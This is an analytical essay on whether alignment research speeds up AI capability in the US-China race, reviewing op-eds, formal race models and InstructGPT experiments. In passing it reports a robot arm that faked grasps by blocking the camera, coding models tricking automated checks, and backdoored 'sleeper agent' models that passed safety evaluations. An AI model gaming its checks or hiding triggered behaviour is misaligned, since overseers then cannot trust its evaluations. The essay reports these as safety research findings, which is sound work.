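# Alignment Research and the AI Race between the United States and China: Does Safety Investment Speed Up Capability, and Who Gains?

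## The claim that alignment research wins an AI race

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. The United States and China are competing to build and use the most capable AI systems. Some American advocates argue that alignment research speeds up a country's progress in this competition, though many officials and executives think it slows a country down. The plainest statement of the advocates' view is *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, an op-ed that The Wall Street Journal published on December 1, 2025. Its writers, Judd Rosenblatt and Cameron Berg, are the chief executive and a research director of AE Studio, a technology company with its own alignment team. Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) wrote that alignment research "accelerates AI capabilities", that Beijing understands this while many American policymakers do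 not, and that whoever solves the technical problems builds the more capable systems and wins the race.

Their immediate complaint was that the Pentagon was negotiating contracts worth up to $200 million each with AI companies but, in their view, investing nothing comparable in keeping the systems steerable and secure. They wanted the government to fund neglected alignment research directly, include alignment work in large defense contracts, and attach alignment requirements to AI research zones on federal land.

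The op-ed is weakest on Beijing. Rosenblatt and Berg cite an $8.2 billion Chinese fund for the AI industry, the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" in Chinese policy since 2017, and Chinese military strategists' insistence on systems that stay under command. None of this is evidence that Chinese planners expect alignment research to make models more capable. A government can want all of it because it fears losing control of machines or of its own officers, and still believe that control slows progress.

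### The systems and their makers

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, programs whose behavior comes from as many as trillions of numerical parameters that no engineer sets by hand. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, outlines how these models are trained. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text and gains a great deal of knowledge and skill in the process. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts a math problem or a piece of code and receives a reward when it succeeds. Since late 2024, a growing share of progress has come from this second stage. Developers also use a variant called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a model toward answers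 that people prefer.

Because the network learns its behavior from rewards and examples, it can learn something close to the intended goal but not the same. CNAS describes a robotic arm that researchers trained on human feedback to grasp objects. The arm instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked to observers like a successful grasp. Alignment researchers try to prevent, detect and repair such faults, and much of their work happens in the same stage of training that gives a model its skill at tasks. This overlap is a large part of why people disagree about whether alignment helps or hinders capability.

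All of this uses compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that developers need to train and run models. While chips are running an alignment experiment, they can't be used for other work.

In December 2026 the main American developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google and xAI. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) named the same four as the leaders a year earlier. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. Chinese companies have released many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. However, *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* (Hsu) says Chinese authorities have reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access. The American developers are ahead, but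 by mid-2026 few people thought their lead was comfortable. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described Moonshot as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) found that American policymakers faced a choice of direction as a result.

### How the argument grew

AE Studio's staff developed the underlying idea in 2024. Alignment researchers had long used the term "alignment tax" for the capability, money or time a developer loses by making a model aligned, and had assumed that the tax could at best be zero. AE Studio proposed that it could be negative, meaning that the properties that make a system safe would also make it perform better, so developers would adopt the safe design out of self-interest. The leading example was RLHF, which alignment researchers developed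 to make models less harmful and every major developer adopted because it made models more useful. At this stage the company presented the idea as a speculative hope and granted that some tradeoffs between safety and performance would remain.

By early 2025 the claim had become a pitch to Washington. One version compared alignment to solar power, an expensive ideal that became the cheap option after decades of investment. *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025), which addressed conservatives, used the F-16 instead. The plane's designers insisted on a light airframe and military leaders thought them naïve, but the F-16 beat heavier rivals and sold around the world. The analogy is of limited help because the designers chose a light airframe to make the plane more agile, whereas it is disputed whether alignment improves an AI system's performance.

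Rosenblatt also listed ten technical papers as examples of alignment that pays. Some are about alignment only on a generous reading. One describes a search procedure in which a model generates, recombines and refines its answers to planning problems, and Rosenblatt counts this as "aligning the inference process itself". By that standard almost any improvement in a model's answers is alignment research, and the claim that alignment raises capability becomes true by definition. Another paper on the list, about mitigating the alignment tax of RLHF, found that averaging a model's parameters from before and after the training preserved most of its original abilities. This shows that the tax can be reduced, but also that it exists. Rosenblatt did concede that not every technique yields a gain, and concluded that "on balance, alignment is not a cost".

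By December he had dropped the concession, and he and Berg wrote without qualification that alignment research accelerates capability. Another op-ed in the Journal in July 2026, which the Hindustan Times (2026) reprinted as *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, went further. AE Studio summarizes its message in its *Media & writing* list as "Winning the AI race and making AI safe are the same problem." The claim had some new technical basis, since AE Studio and Anthropic had been developing a way to confine dangerous knowledge to modules inside a model that a developer can switch on or off. A developer with such a switch might not have to choose between a model that knows a lot of biology and a model that is safe to sell. Even so, "the same problem" is a considerably stronger claim than "the tax might be negative," and the advocates moved from one to the other in about two years.

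Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), writing from outside the company, made a more careful version of the argument in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, a polemic mostly about American chip policy. He wrote that more alignment and security work "at anything like current margins" would help the United States against China "by enabling better diffusion and use of AI". This differs from the AE Studio argument in two ways. It applies only to increases from the current level of spending, which Mowshowitz thinks is far too low, and implies nothing about the value of further increases once spending is much higher. The benefit also comes mainly through adoption, the spread of AI through an economy or army, so the claim could hold even if alignment work never raised test scores.

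CNAS explains the mechanism that Mowshowitz leaves implicit. Organizations limit what an AI system may see and do. For example, they may restrict the data an intelligence analysis system can use, or prevent a planning system from executing its own plans. These limits mattered little when models could not do much, but they rule out more useful work as models improve. CNAS therefore expects lack of trust to replace lack of capability as the constraint on deployment. A country whose models could be trusted with wider access could then get more from them than a rival with equally capable models that its military did not trust with that access. This is a forecast, but it supports the argument without stretching the meaning of "alignment".

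Mowshowitz does not think that beating China should come first, but he was arguing with people who do, on their own terms. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that it was strange to help them. If a race is dangerous, he asked, why help one side run it better, and what happens to the prospects for international cooperation? Ngo's objection concerns what people should do if the factual claim is true, not whether it is true.

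### The case that safety costs speed

The opposing argument is that a developer has a fixed number of good researchers and a fixed supply of chips, so whatever goes to safety does not go to the next model. CNAS wants more alignment work but accepts that this trade-off exists. It notes that the leading companies are fighting for market share, with hundreds of billions of dollars in valuation at stake, and find it hard to divert talent and compute toward problems that may arise later. A rival that skips the safety work can use those resources for its next model. If it is also behind, its job is easier because it can follow a path others have already found.

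In January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, adopted a version of this reasoning as policy. In its AI strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) tells commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and calls for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. The Decoder reported in *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* that a later strategy for warships and Marine Corps units repeats the tradeoff.

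Companies with a reputation for caution have reached a related conclusion. Anthropic once pledged to stop training if its models' capabilities ran too far ahead of its safety measures, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that any one company could slow down without regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research at all. The familiar argument about China applies the same reasoning to countries. On a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The Myth of the AI Race*, Alvin Wang Graylin summarized that argument as "if we slow down, China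 won't" and rejected it more bluntly than most of its critics do.

These arguments are serious, but only some of them concern alignment research. Safety investment also includes other work, and each kind affects a race differently. Alignment research changes how a model behaves, and may or may not improve it in other respects. Testing takes time and lets the developer learn what the model does. Security adds nothing to a model's abilities, but it can stop a rival from stealing them. Holding back a finished model reduces revenue and use, but the developer can keep training the next one, whereas a halt in training slows progress directly. Anthropic's argument concerns halts, while the Department of War is mostly worried about slow approval and fielding. Someone could accept both arguments and still believe, with Rosenblatt and Berg, that alignment research makes models better. Evidence that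 RLHF improved a chatbot is not evidence that a six-month pause would be harmless.

### Four steps from research to victory

For alignment research to win a race, four things have to be true.

1. Alignment work raises capability, by more than the same people and chips would have raised it elsewhere.
2. The country that pays for the work keeps most of the gain.
3. The gain is large enough to matter beside the other forces that set the lead.
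4. The rival's response does not cancel it.

A little arithmetic shows how they fit together. Measure the American lead in months. Suppose an alignment project yields *g* months of progress and uses up resources that would otherwise have yielded *c* months. A share *s* of the gain reaches Chinese developers at no cost to them, and whatever Beijing does in reply closes the gap by another *r* months. The lead then changes by

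*g*(1 − *s*) − *c* − *r*.

Suppose alignment research advances American models by three months but also delays them by one, and China does not respond. If half the three-month gain leaks to China, the American lead grows by half a month. If four-fifths leaks, the lead shrinks by 0.4 months, even though American models are two months better than they would have been. The numbers are invented, but research can be well worth doing and still narrow the lead of the country that does it.

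The first step depends on what kind of fault the research repairs. A developer who stops a coding model from tricking automated checks has a better product. Other faults do not show up in performance. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears, and these passed standard safety evaluations. Removing such a trigger makes a model much safer to give to an army but probably does not change its test scores. Rosenblatt and Berg want public money for this sort of problem because, they argue, private labs neglect it as commercially unimportant. This is hard to reconcile with their main claim, since labs would have a strong commercial reason to do the research if it made models noticeably more capable. The best reply is that companies in a close contest plan only months ahead and pass up research that takes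 years to produce benefits. That is plausible, but it makes the capability gain a prediction about work that nobody has yet done.

Even if the gain is real, it may not stay in the United States, and the best evidence against Rosenblatt here is his own writing. In *How Trump can make AI safe*, a commentary in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, he described China's strategy as one of replicating Western advances. In his essay for conservatives, he praises the "network effect" by which the whole field benefits as more organizations share their alignment findings. The December op-ed mentions the indictment of a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI secrets while working for Beijing. A country that copies published methods and steals unpublished ones will get alignment methods too. It could also use them selectively. RLHF trains a model to give whatever kind of answers its raters are told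 to reward, so a rival could use it to make models more helpful without training them to refuse dangerous requests. This objection is weaker against Mowshowitz's version of the claim, because a training method is probably easier to copy than an army's experience of which systems it can trust with which tasks.

A gain from alignment research can also be real and kept from rivals but too small to make a noticeable difference to the race. Both sets of advocates seem to rank compute above alignment when they are explaining who is ahead rather than trying to persuade. Mowshowitz wrote that the future "depends on who has the compute", and opposed loosening export controls for that reason. Rosenblatt, in the Review-Journal, thought it lucky that China had not made the massive computing investments that advanced AI requires. If a few large data centers or a change in chip policy can move the lead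 by many months, an alignment method that gains three weeks is worthwhile for the company that uses it but has little effect on the race.

The op-ed's premise weakens its conclusion, because if Chinese leaders also understand that alignment research speeds up capability, they will fund it too, and the lead will stay roughly where it was. They might also respond to a highly publicized American program to "beat China" by pushing their own developers to move faster and test less, which is presumably why Rosenblatt's Review-Journal piece warned against forcing China to see AI as "a zero-sum race". There are signs that Chinese developers feel pressure to invest in alignment. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argued that safety is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a minor concern. For anyone mainly worried about dangerous AI, two countries matching each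 other's alignment budgets would be an excellent result, even though neither would gain a lead.

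## What models of AI races predict

Economists and philosophers have studied AI races with formal models in which each competitor decides how much to spend on safety. Almost all of these models assume that spending on safety slows a competitor down. They can show what follows from this assumption, but not whether it is true.

### Why racing teams cut safety

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a winner that took no precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

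A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

To see why safety falls, suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, the follower can win by choosing a level just under 0.7. Winning this way is worth almost 0.7 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The follower therefore cuts its safety, and the leader has to cut its own in response. This stops when the leader's safety falls to its lead divided by the enmity, which is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. At that point the follower no longer gains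 by overtaking, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With an enmity of 1 it would be 80 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 could choose complete safety. In this model a lead allows a team to be careful, which helps explain why some people who worry about AI disasters still want their own side to be far ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. If both capabilities become public, the winner's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, and the chance of disaster rises to two thirds. The risk rises because close contests are more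 common than lopsided ones, and teams that can see they are close cut their precautions severely.

This result has not held up as a general rule. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe later work in which publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a race between bitter rivals where cutting corners nearly guarantees victory. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is close to that exception, since the team with the highest score always wins.

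The minus sign in *c* − *s* matters more for the question of who gains from alignment research. It means that a team loses one unit from its score for each unit of safety it adds. Rosenblatt and Berg reject this assumption, so the model is not evidence against them.

### If safety work returns some capability

It is easy to change the assumption and see what happens. The example that follows is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from none of the papers. It uses the earlier formula for the lead, now counted in units of capability instead of months, and leaves out any response from the rival. A unit of safety costs the investor 1 and returns *g*, and a share *d* of that return also reaches the rival, so the investor's lead changes by

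*g*(1 − *d*) − 1.

Let *g* be 1.5, so that safety work adds more to the investor's capability than it takes away. If a fifth of the return leaks to the rival, the investor gains 0.5, the rival gains 0.3, and the lead grows by 0.2. If half leaks, the investor still gains 0.5, but the rival gains 0.75 and the lead shrinks by 0.25. The lead stays the same if one third leaks. With a more productive method, more can leak before the lead shrinks. If *g* were 3, the lead would grow as long as less than two thirds of the return reached the rival.

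When the leak is small, the result of the race described by Armstrong and colleagues reverses. Each team now improves its score by adding safety, so both add as much as they can and competition makes the outcome safer. The AE Studio argument describes this case. When half of the return leaks and both teams invest, each gains 1.25 and the gap between them stays the same. If one of them stops, it still receives 0.75 from the other's work and moves ahead by 0.25. A team that cares only about winning would therefore stop, even though investing would make it more capable in absolute terms.

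The formula somewhat understates how much alignment research helps the investor's lead, because it subtracts a full 1 for the capability research the investor gave up. That would be right if the capability research would have stayed secret, but capability research leaks too. If half of it would also have reached the rival, giving it up reduces the lead by only 0.5, and the lead grows by 0.25 overall instead of shrinking by 0.25. When both kinds of research leak equally, alignment research widens the lead whenever *g* is above 1. The advocates' case is weakest if developers publish their alignment methods and keep their capability methods secret, since the investor would then be giving up private gains for shared ones.

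The value of *g* also depends on which unit of safety it describes. A developer that wants to stay ahead will fund the most productive alignment work first and stop when the next project would no longer improve its position. Any further work that a government funds will then narrow the developer's lead, unless developers neglect alignment work that would help them, as Rosenblatt and Berg say they do.

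### Compute prices and the safety tax

Jensen and colleagues came closer than most modelers to treating the tradeoff between safety and performance as an open question. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and each developer may cause a disaster that hurts everyone. They call the alignment tax a "safety tax" and represent it with a number, *θ*. When a developer's performance rises by 1 percent, its odds of avoiding disaster fall by *θ* percent unless it spends more on safety.

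They asked whether cheaper compute makes a race safer. It lets a developer buy more performance and more safety, but the extra performance makes its system harder to keep safe. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute used for them, and a developer quadruples both amounts of compute. Performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would double the odds of avoiding disaster, but the higher performance lowers them. Overall, the odds end up about 40 percent better if *θ* is 0.5 and about 30 percent worse if *θ* is 1.5. For identical competitors, cheaper compute helps when the gain from extra safety compute exceeds the loss from extra performance. They summarize this loosely as safety scaling faster than performance.

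The size of the tax also determines which developer a government should help. When the tradeoff between safety and performance is strong, two evenly matched developers push each other into cutting corners, so it is usually better to subsidize the more productive one. If there is little or no tradeoff, developers stay careful even in a close contest, and helping the weaker one can be better. A large enough subsidy makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because it puts one developer so far ahead of its rivals that it can stop worrying about performance. But a modest subsidy can make the race more dangerous, even if the recipient is somewhat more cautious than its competitors.

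Jensen and colleagues allow *θ* to be negative, which means that better performance makes safety easier to achieve. Their example is self-driving cars, which customers will buy only if they are both safe and capable. The advocates' negative alignment tax runs in the other direction, since they claim that alignment research accelerates capability. Even this model leaves that effect out, because performance depends only on the compute a developer spends on performance.

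### Racing when nobody wants to

Recent papers focus more on why competitors race toward something they consider dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more companies, each one puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

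Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, starts from a similar puzzle. The United States and China are accelerating AI development, although the standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that an investor facing extreme uncertainty will wait. Tan models the two countries as players who each fear that the other will move first.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer but does not always make it more dangerous. The extra resources can leave room for more safety work when there are few companies, but they raise the risk when there are many. According to UChicago Harris, a company that can credibly commit to moving slowly should cause its rivals to slow down too. If the same were true of countries, the usual complaint that China won't slow down would be partly mistaken, although a government would find it much harder to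 make such a commitment credible.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two competing firms will hold back without any outside authority. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than capability does at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race anyway, or avoid the risk by keeping pace with the threshold.

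The firms' behavior depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives once capability is above the threshold. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the top speed of capability. If the hazard is constant and below 0.5, firms tied at the threshold will not keep pace with the threshold forever. Above 1, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium (a situation where neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan). Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, a leader facing a rival determined to race receives 0.3396 per unit of its current profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once, a small difference but enough to keep the race going.

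Faster alignment progress makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 0.9 of top speed in the same example, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up little growth. Some racing would still occur in the version of the model where the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold. Secrecy makes restraint harder. If outsiders learn about a model only when the developer releases it six months later, a firm that secretly races while safety advances at half speed gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react.

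Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, alignment research helps everyone by raising a threshold that both countries share, which gives both a good reason to want more of it. But neither country gets ahead by funding it, and nobody in the model chooses how fast the threshold rises.

### Three labs in a race

The most detailed numbers come from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University. The paper models three labs racing through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model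 less dangerous, and a slower takeoff gives the labs more time to accumulate it.

When the labs race, each puts half of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. They finish in 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule set the same capability research share for every lab, the share that maximized their joint payoff would be 0.06 percent of compute. The takeoff period would then last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 5.8 percent.

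The difference arises because the labs compete for a commercial prize and share a hazard. A lab that arrives a year before a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by about 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three, but each lab counts only the damage to itself when it decides how fast to go. Gan measures the combined effect by calculating how much a month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a lab accepts it. Under the common rule, the labs require a reduction of 0.25 percent, which equals their monthly discount rate. A racing lab also reduces its odds of winning by waiting, so it loses 2.75 percent from a month of delay. Because it counts only a third of the hazard it removes, it requires a reduction three times as large as that loss, or about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

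If every lab had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, the probability of catastrophe under racing would fall only to 53.6 percent, because the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1 percent. Gan uses this result to argue that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not regulate speed, will not slow the race.

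Better alignment methods run into the same difficulty. If safety research were 25 percent more productive and nobody changed speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs would respond to the lower danger by going faster, so it would fall only to 66 percent. The labs would still be safer overall, but the added speed would cancel about a quarter of the improvement. This route from alignment research to speed differs from the one Rosenblatt and Berg have in mind, because the research need not make any model more capable. It makes going faster less dangerous, so labs move resources toward capability.

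Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone making them. All three would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance the others' models, so each would have to take into account all the hazard it created. Real publication is slower and less complete, and Gan notes that published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. This omission is serious for the question of China, because a foreign lab that read everything and published nothing could use the American findings to get ahead, and the contest would return. If both countries published everything, the argument would apply to both, but neither would have a lead to protect.

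Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI. Gan assumed that compute doubles every six months and that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value, then set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to spend half of their compute on research. The finding that the contest drives most of the race therefore results partly from how Gan set up the calculation. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan does it first, but only 39 percent if Gan does it after making each lab count all of its own hazard. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the two figures are 69 and 20 percent. If it is below about 12 percent, no setting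 of the contest makes labs spend half of their compute on research, and the calculation fails.

### A leader and a follower

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a foreign competitor. It models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes about 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. In this scenario, diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan inferred that figure, rather than measuring it, by fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's estimates that the follower is about six months behind and would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

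In those estimates, a country six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a stationary leader, because as the gap narrows it has less to copy and must rely on its own slower research. A leader that depends on being hard to copy therefore has more time than its lead in months suggests. Better security could give it more still. If the leader halved the rate of diffusion, catch-up would take 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, would make it 13.5 months. Small cuts of equal proportion to either rate would delay catch-up by about the same amount.

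Gan's equation can also show how long a gain from alignment research would last, although Gan does not use it for this, and safety research never affects capability in the paper. Suppose alignment research gave the leader a one-time advance in capability. Ignoring the way research speeds up as models improve, a diffusion rate of 10.6 percent a month would erase half of the extra lead in six and a half months and nearly three quarters of it within a year. An equal gain from capability research would shrink just as fast, so leakage would not be a reason to prefer one over the other. Either way, a country would have to keep producing such advances to stay ahead. RAND, an American research organization, describes two views of whether an early advantage in AGI would last. On one view, rivals invest and imitate until the advantage wears away, and the main uncertainty is how fast. On the other,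 AGI could be different enough from earlier technologies for a leader to keep its advantage.

The companion paper gives the clearest formal support for the fear that safety measures can backfire. The common rule that looked attractive for three domestic labs would let the foreign follower overtake them after about 13.6 months. A different rule, which slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling, reduces the leader's own probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the same rule raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent. The rule slows the leader late in the takeoff period, so the follower catches up when both countries' models are most dangerous. A rule that fixed research at 5 percent of compute and safety at 25 percent throughout would lower the global probability to 41 percent. So even in a model where the rival never slows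 down, a safety rule can greatly reduce the risk or increase it, depending largely on when it slows development.

In this model, two rivals can also make alignment research part of an agreement. If both countries pause and pay for inspections, their compute keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed would catch up. The follower would need 12 months at the beginning but only 5.74 after two years. As that time shrinks, the inspections needed to deter cheating become more expensive, and in Gan's main example they stop being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. This requirement makes neither country more capable, but it gives both more time before the agreement breaks down. Agreement is harder between close rivals.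 If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start unless inspections became cheaper.

### What the models take as given

None of these models treats alignment research as a source of capability. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score. Jensen and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan assume that safety work uses resources developers could otherwise use to go faster, and Fudenberg and Koh treat it as exogenous. None of the models is evidence that safety research slows a country down, because the modelers assumed that at the start. The example with *g* and *d* is not evidence for the opposite conclusion either. Measuring how much capability a given alignment method adds requires training models with it.

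The results also depend on quantities that nobody has measured. Gan concedes that there is no evidence to guide the numbers for how much each country values survival and control, and those numbers help determine when an agreement fails. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, instead lets readers enter their own probability of doom with sliders. Even with agreed numbers, theory may not predict the outcome. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the model does not determine which one two real governments would end up in. It also treats each competitor as a single decision-maker who calculates carefully. That is a strong assumption about a government, and experiments with human players give some idea of how strong.

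### Less time for safety research

Even if alignment research does speed up a country's AI, the speed can itself be bad for safety. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that researchers learn about safety partly by working with the best models available. If a race makes progress twice as fast, each generation of models is at the frontier for half as long. All else being equal, researchers will have learned less about safety by the time any given level of capability arrives. Competitors also have an incentive to assign their people and AI systems to capability instead of safety, which makes the shortage of safety knowledge worse.

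Alignment research that accelerates capability would have the same effect. Suppose a generation of models would normally last twelve months, but a new alignment method makes progress 50% faster and shortens it to eight. Unless the method also makes each month of safety research at least 1.5 times as productive, researchers will know less about safety when the next generation arrives than they would have without the method. A method that helps researchers understand what a model is doing might well increase their productivity that much, but one that mostly makes a model better at following instructions could succeed commercially without doing so.

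The argument depends on safety knowledge growing with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that it depends mostly on having better models, in which case slowing AI development would delay it too. Researchers often can't tell whether findings about weak models will hold for stronger ones, so they may need the stronger ones to make progress. Capable models can also do alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that many of the dangers have nothing to do with misaligned AI. For example, averting a preventive war between rivals requires legislation, public debate and diplomacy, which better models do little to speed up.

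In Gan's calculations, a lab that keeps its safety share fixed gains the same amount of safety knowledge every month, however capable its models are, which is why delay is so valuable. If labs learned nothing about safety, slowing down would only add months of exposure to danger, so racing labs would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

Time for research is also not enough to persuade a country to stop racing unilaterally. In a table of payoffs by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a country that races alone receives 4 and its rival receives 0, while two countries that both hold back receive 3 each. After counting the dangers of a race, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1. Each country still does better by racing, because it receives 1 instead of 0 if its rival races and 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back. The paper's case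 for restraint therefore depends on the further claim that one country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race.

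## Experiments on whether alignment methods make models more capable

To measure an alignment tax, researchers compare a model before and after training it with an alignment method. Some experiments ask people which of two answers they prefer. Others count correct answers on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, or count how often the model goes along with harmful requests. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a claim that alignment improves performance means little unless it specifies the measure.

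### How RLHF works

Researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that OpenAI applied to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters.

1. Contractors write good answers to a sample of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 requests.
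2. The model writes several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and the contractors rank them. A separate "reward model" learns to predict the rankings.
3. The model from step 1 answers about 31,000 requests. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The last step uses the reward model's scores instead of human rankings, so the training is limited by how accurately the model predicts what people would prefer. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose rankings they were trained on about 72 percent of the time, and those of other contractors about 70 percent of the time.

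### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

OpenAI named the tuned models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the compute used for GPT-3, not counting the contractors' work. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers at the time, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model. This is the right comparison for a race because it weighs alignment against another use of the same money.

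The tuning gave users access to abilities that the models mostly had already, so the result does not show that the small model had more knowledge than the large one or could solve harder problems. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more story ideas, while InstructGPT began the story. The tuning also made the models more reliable. When a task required them to stick to a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

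The tuned models scored lower on several public benchmarks, which tested reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag), and translation from French to English. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing some of the original pretraining into step 3, so that the model was still trained on next-word prediction while it learned to score well with the reward model. With this change, the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored below it on the other three, and contractors liked its answers about as much as before. Penalizing the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point was simpler but worked less well.

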